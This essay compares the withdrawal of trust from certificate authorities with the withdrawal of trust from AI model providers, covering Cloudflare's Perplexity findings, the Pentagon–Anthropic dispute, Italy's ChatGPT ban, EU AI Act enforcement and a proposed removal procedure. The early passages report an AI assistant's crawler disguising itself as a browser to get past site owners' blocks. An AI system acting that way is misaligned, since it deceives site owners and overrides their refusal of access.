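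Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out Cloudflare's case in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had blocked both of its declared programs. Cloudflare therefore bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. It used each site's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, to tell them all to stay away, and it added firewall rules against Perplexity's programs. Cloudflare staff then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed descriptions of their contents.

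Cloudflare also found that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests came from another program disguised as the Chrome browser on a Mac, using internet addresses not on Perplexity's published list. The declared program made 20–25 million requests a day and the disguised one made 3–6 million. Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Besides delisting Perplexity, Cloudflare added the disguised program to a blocking rule that non-paying customers can also use.

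Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or blamed it for someone else's traffic. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity attributed the 3–6 million requests to BrowserBase, an outside service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user differs from a traditional crawler. Daring Fireball (2025) objected that none of this explained the false identity.

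The test on new domains is strong evidence that Perplexity could access pages whose owners had refused it, since nobody else had published their contents. It doesn't show who sent the millions of disguised requests, for which outsiders have to rely on Cloudflare's analysis. If Perplexity's figure is right, it was behind at most 1.5% of them. But a site owner who has refused access can fairly object to even one disguised request. Even if Perplexity's argument about users is correct, it doesn't justify an assistant pretending to be a browser.

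Cloudflare published its method, so anyone with a new domain could have repeated the test. Google offered no such test when it distrusted Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. However, Cloudflare's post doesn't mention any advance warning, time to respond or appeal, and Cloudflare sells the blocking tools it recommended. The penalty was also narrow, because Perplexity kept its customers and, when a block worked, still answered from other websites, though more vaguely.

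### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went much further in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted Claude "for all lawful uses", and on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

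| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington |
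| 26 March | The California court suspends one designation |
| 8 April | The Washington court declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Hegseth had used two laws, which led to two separate cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. As a result, one designation is no longer in force while the other still is. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Washington case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear that case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

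The Department mainly argued that no supplier should "insert itself into the chain of command", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic could alter its models, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. He doubted that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch" and that its limits covered two broad kinds of use, not individual operations. Still, the Department had a real concern, because a military that plans around a model depends on whatever the company trains into the next version.

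Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the evidence slim. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions she was reviewing. The Department had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not "trust" a company that was increasingly hostile to it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and should have heard from the company before acting. She also pointed out that right after the designation, the Department was still pursuing a contract and telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

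The Washington court applied the other law, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because it restricts what its product does, even with good motives. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions. It also accepted that the Department could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage rather than "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

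Root programs also act on lost confidence, as Mozilla did with TrustCor. But Mozilla questioned TrustCor in public before it decided, and a browser maker that drops a CA doesn't forbid other companies to deal with it. Lin accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers, but she objected to the penalties beyond that, including the order that contractors have no dealings with Anthropic even on civilian work. The formal letter was narrower than that order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. He said that most customers were unaffected.

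Anthropic also thought it contradictory that the Department barred contractors from using Claude immediately but kept using Claude itself for up to six months. Browser makers do much the same when they set a distrust-after date, so this is easier to defend than the Department's continued negotiations with a company it considered a danger.

The removal took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. In early October, a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. One of the world's richest customers had therefore needed about seven months to remove them. Michael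 told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A narrower complaint can produce a much shorter ban. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users the next day.

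In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain what it did with people's data, let them object to having that data used in training, and ask users to confirm their age. It made enough of these changes to reopen the service on 28 April.

The Garante could end the ban quickly because each condition was something OpenAI could do and the Garante could check. The Pentagon's demand was also specific, but Anthropic considered it unacceptable, so a clear condition works only if the provider is willing to accept it. Users could get round the Italian ban with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

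### What the European Commission can order

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the American dispute could not happen in the same way in Europe. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to have such a model taken off the market, but it sets out several steps before that.

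1. The Commission can ask the provider for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. It can also do this to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger on a European scale from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can trigger such an investigation by issuing an alert.
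3. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of such a model may offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

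The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The Washington court accepted the same sequence in Anthropic's case.

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not yet appear to have had any model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which is unsurprising because it has had these powers for only four months.

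The Commission's power under Article 93 is the closest equivalent for models to a root program's power, and it comes with more procedure than any browser maker offers. Its first weakness is that the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and doesn't explain what recalling a model involves. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new customers, while recalling one means getting it back or disabling it for those who already have it. Neither definition fits a model file that thousands of companies have copied. The second weakness is that Article 93 sets no transition period for businesses that have built products on a model, so the Commission would have to work one out in each case.

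### Replacing a model is harder than replacing a certificate

Changing models may affect every task a company uses the model for, whereas a website's visitors can't tell when it changes its CA. Instructions that worked with the old model may fail with the new one, and so may the checks that staff wrote to catch the old model's usual mistakes. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Users who had learned how Claude tends to fail also had to learn how another model behaves.

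Small differences matter most in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps, and one error spoils the result. If the old model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes the task in

0.995^20 = 90.5%

of attempts. A new model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in

0.99^20 = 81.8%

The failure rate per step differs by half a percentage point, but the failure rate for the whole task almost doubles, from 9.5% to 18.2%. The customer might not discover this until it has run the whole task many times, so testing takes up much of the migration.

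The replacement model is sometimes better. Michael said that soldiers who used the Maven intelligence system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision, but models improve so quickly that he may well have been right. Certificates can also be hard to replace, as they were for Symantec customers whose devices accepted only particular ones, but that level of difficulty is normal for models.

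### There are few providers to move to

Dozens of CAs can issue a website certificate, while only a handful of companies make the most capable models. If a provider with a share s of all the work disappears, the others have to grow by

s / (1 − s)

to take it over. For a provider with 25% of the work, that is 33%. For one with 40%, it is 67%. Let's Encrypt's removal would demand even more growth from other CAs, but signing a certificate takes very little computing. Running a large model takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and a provider can't add a third to its data centres in a few months.

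The web needs central gatekeepers because one bad certificate authority endangers people who have never heard of it. That reason applies less to model providers, since a company that distrusts one can protect its own work by choosing another. This weakens the case for removing a provider on everyone's behalf, at least when its customers know what they are buying.

It doesn't help people who deal with someone else's agent. The marketplace in the earlier example didn't choose the model behind the hotel's orders, and a patient doesn't choose the model that reads a scan. A gatekeeper has the best claim to act for them. It could start by requiring companies to disclose which model they use, which would let many of these people decide for themselves.

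### Nobody can recall downloaded weights

Some providers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the provider's help or knowledge. Distrusting such a provider can stop new downloads from the main sites and keep cloud platforms from offering the model, but every existing copy still works. Weights also have no expiry date, unlike eMudhra's bad intermediate certificates, which will expire in 2040 and stop working even on abandoned devices.

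Even a company that wants to remove such a model may struggle to find it. The Pentagon knew that it was using Claude and could order its contractors to stop. Another organisation may have bought software from a supplier that downloaded a model, modified it and renamed it. That organisation would first have to find out what it was running, like the organisations that had no inventory of their trusted roots.

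A downloaded copy avoids the danger that worried the Pentagon, because the provider can't switch it off or change the weights after the customer has tested them. But the copy becomes outdated, and a customer that wants the next version has to trust the provider again. As the majority in Washington observed, the military can't rely on AI that remains "trapped in amber".

### A staged procedure

A gatekeeper withdrawing trust from a provider could borrow most of its steps from the certificate cases. The time periods below are suggestions.

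| Stage | What happens | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Public findings | The gatekeeper publishes its evidence, names the models concerned and explains how outsiders can check it | 0 |
| Answer | The provider replies in public, and customers and researchers comment | By day 30 |
| No new deployments | The gatekeeper publishes a reasoned decision. The provider can't take on new customers, and existing ones can't start new projects | From day 45 |
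| Migration | Customers move to other models, and the provider publishes how many remain each month | Days 45–225 |
| Full removal | Access ends, apart from exceptions that the gatekeeper lists and explains | Day 225 |
| Return | The provider can reapply once an outside tester confirms that it meets the published conditions | Any time after the decision |

If the fault lies in one version of a model, the gatekeeper should apply the procedure only to that version. The provider can then offer a replacement, and switching to it is far easier for customers than changing providers. Removing the whole company makes sense when the problem is its conduct, for example if it hid incidents or repeatedly broke promises to fix them.

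In an emergency, such as when someone discovers a hidden instruction that lets an attacker control the model, the gatekeeper should suspend the dangerous uses that same day and hear the provider's case within two weeks. Someone independent of both should then review the suspension. Lower-risk uses, such as drafting letters for a person to check, might stay available in the meantime.

The conditions for return should be specific, like Italy's, rather than a general demand to "restore confidence". For example, a provider that hid incidents could be required to publish them and let an outside body search its records.

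### Trying it on 10,000 customers

Suppose that a provider with 10,000 business customers has concealed break-ins by its agents, and that the main cloud platforms and regulators all agree to follow this timetable. The figures are invented. The shares of use exclude downloaded copies, which the provider can't see.

| Customers | Number | Share of use | Time needed to move | Still there on day 225 |
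|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple uses, such as summaries | 7,000 | 20% | 30 days | 0 |
| Agents built around the model | 2,400 | 40% | 120 days | 0 |
| Hospitals, banks and others that need official approval | 500 | 40% | 300 days | 500 |
| Companies running downloaded copies | 100 | Unknown | No limit | Up to 100 |

By day 225, at least 94% of the customers have left. But the 500 that need approval account for 40% of the use, and cutting them off could harm patients who had no say in the choice of model. The gatekeeper could give them until day 345 if they let outsiders inspect records of what the model does. Browser makers applied a similar principle when they phased out Symantec's certificates and gave the publicly logged ones the later deadline.

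The first difficulty arises on day 45. Chrome can enforce a cut-off because a certificate carries a log's timestamp, but no public log records when a company began using a model. The accused provider holds those records. An existing customer could also extend the model from one department to the whole company without opening a new account. The cloud platforms could limit each customer to its average use in the month before the findings, but only for customers they serve themselves. This limit is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone's description of a "new project".

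Then there may be nowhere to go. Suppose the provider does 25% of all such work, and its rivals have room for 10% more than they do now. Together they can take on

0.10 × 75% = 7.5%

of all the work, or 30% of what the provider was doing. That covers the 7,000 simple customers and a quarter of the work done by the agents. The rest has to wait for new data centres, even if the customers are ready. Rivals would probably serve whoever paid most, so a hospital might queue behind an advertising agency unless the gatekeeper could get them to set capacity aside.

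The timetable also assumes that the provider survives it. Suppose it earns $100 million a month and spends $90 million, of which $50 million is fixed and the other $40 million rises and falls with use. If there is enough capacity elsewhere and the first two groups leave on time, its income falls to $40 million by day 165. Its costs fall only to

$50 million + 0.40 × $40 million = $66 million

The provider would then be losing $26 million a month while the hospitals and banks were still months from moving. Its best engineers would probably have left too, and it would have little money for the security work its remaining customers needed. If it went bankrupt, those customers would lose the model on an unplanned date.

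The Dutch government dealt with this problem by taking over DigiNotar's systems within hours of withdrawing trust in the company. Taking over a model provider would cost far more and require much rarer skills. A cloud platform that already hosts the model could probably keep a copy running for the last 500 customers, but only if the provider's contract allowed it and someone had agreed to pay. The gatekeeper would need to settle the contract terms and the funding before it published its findings, because the provider's customers could start leaving the same day.
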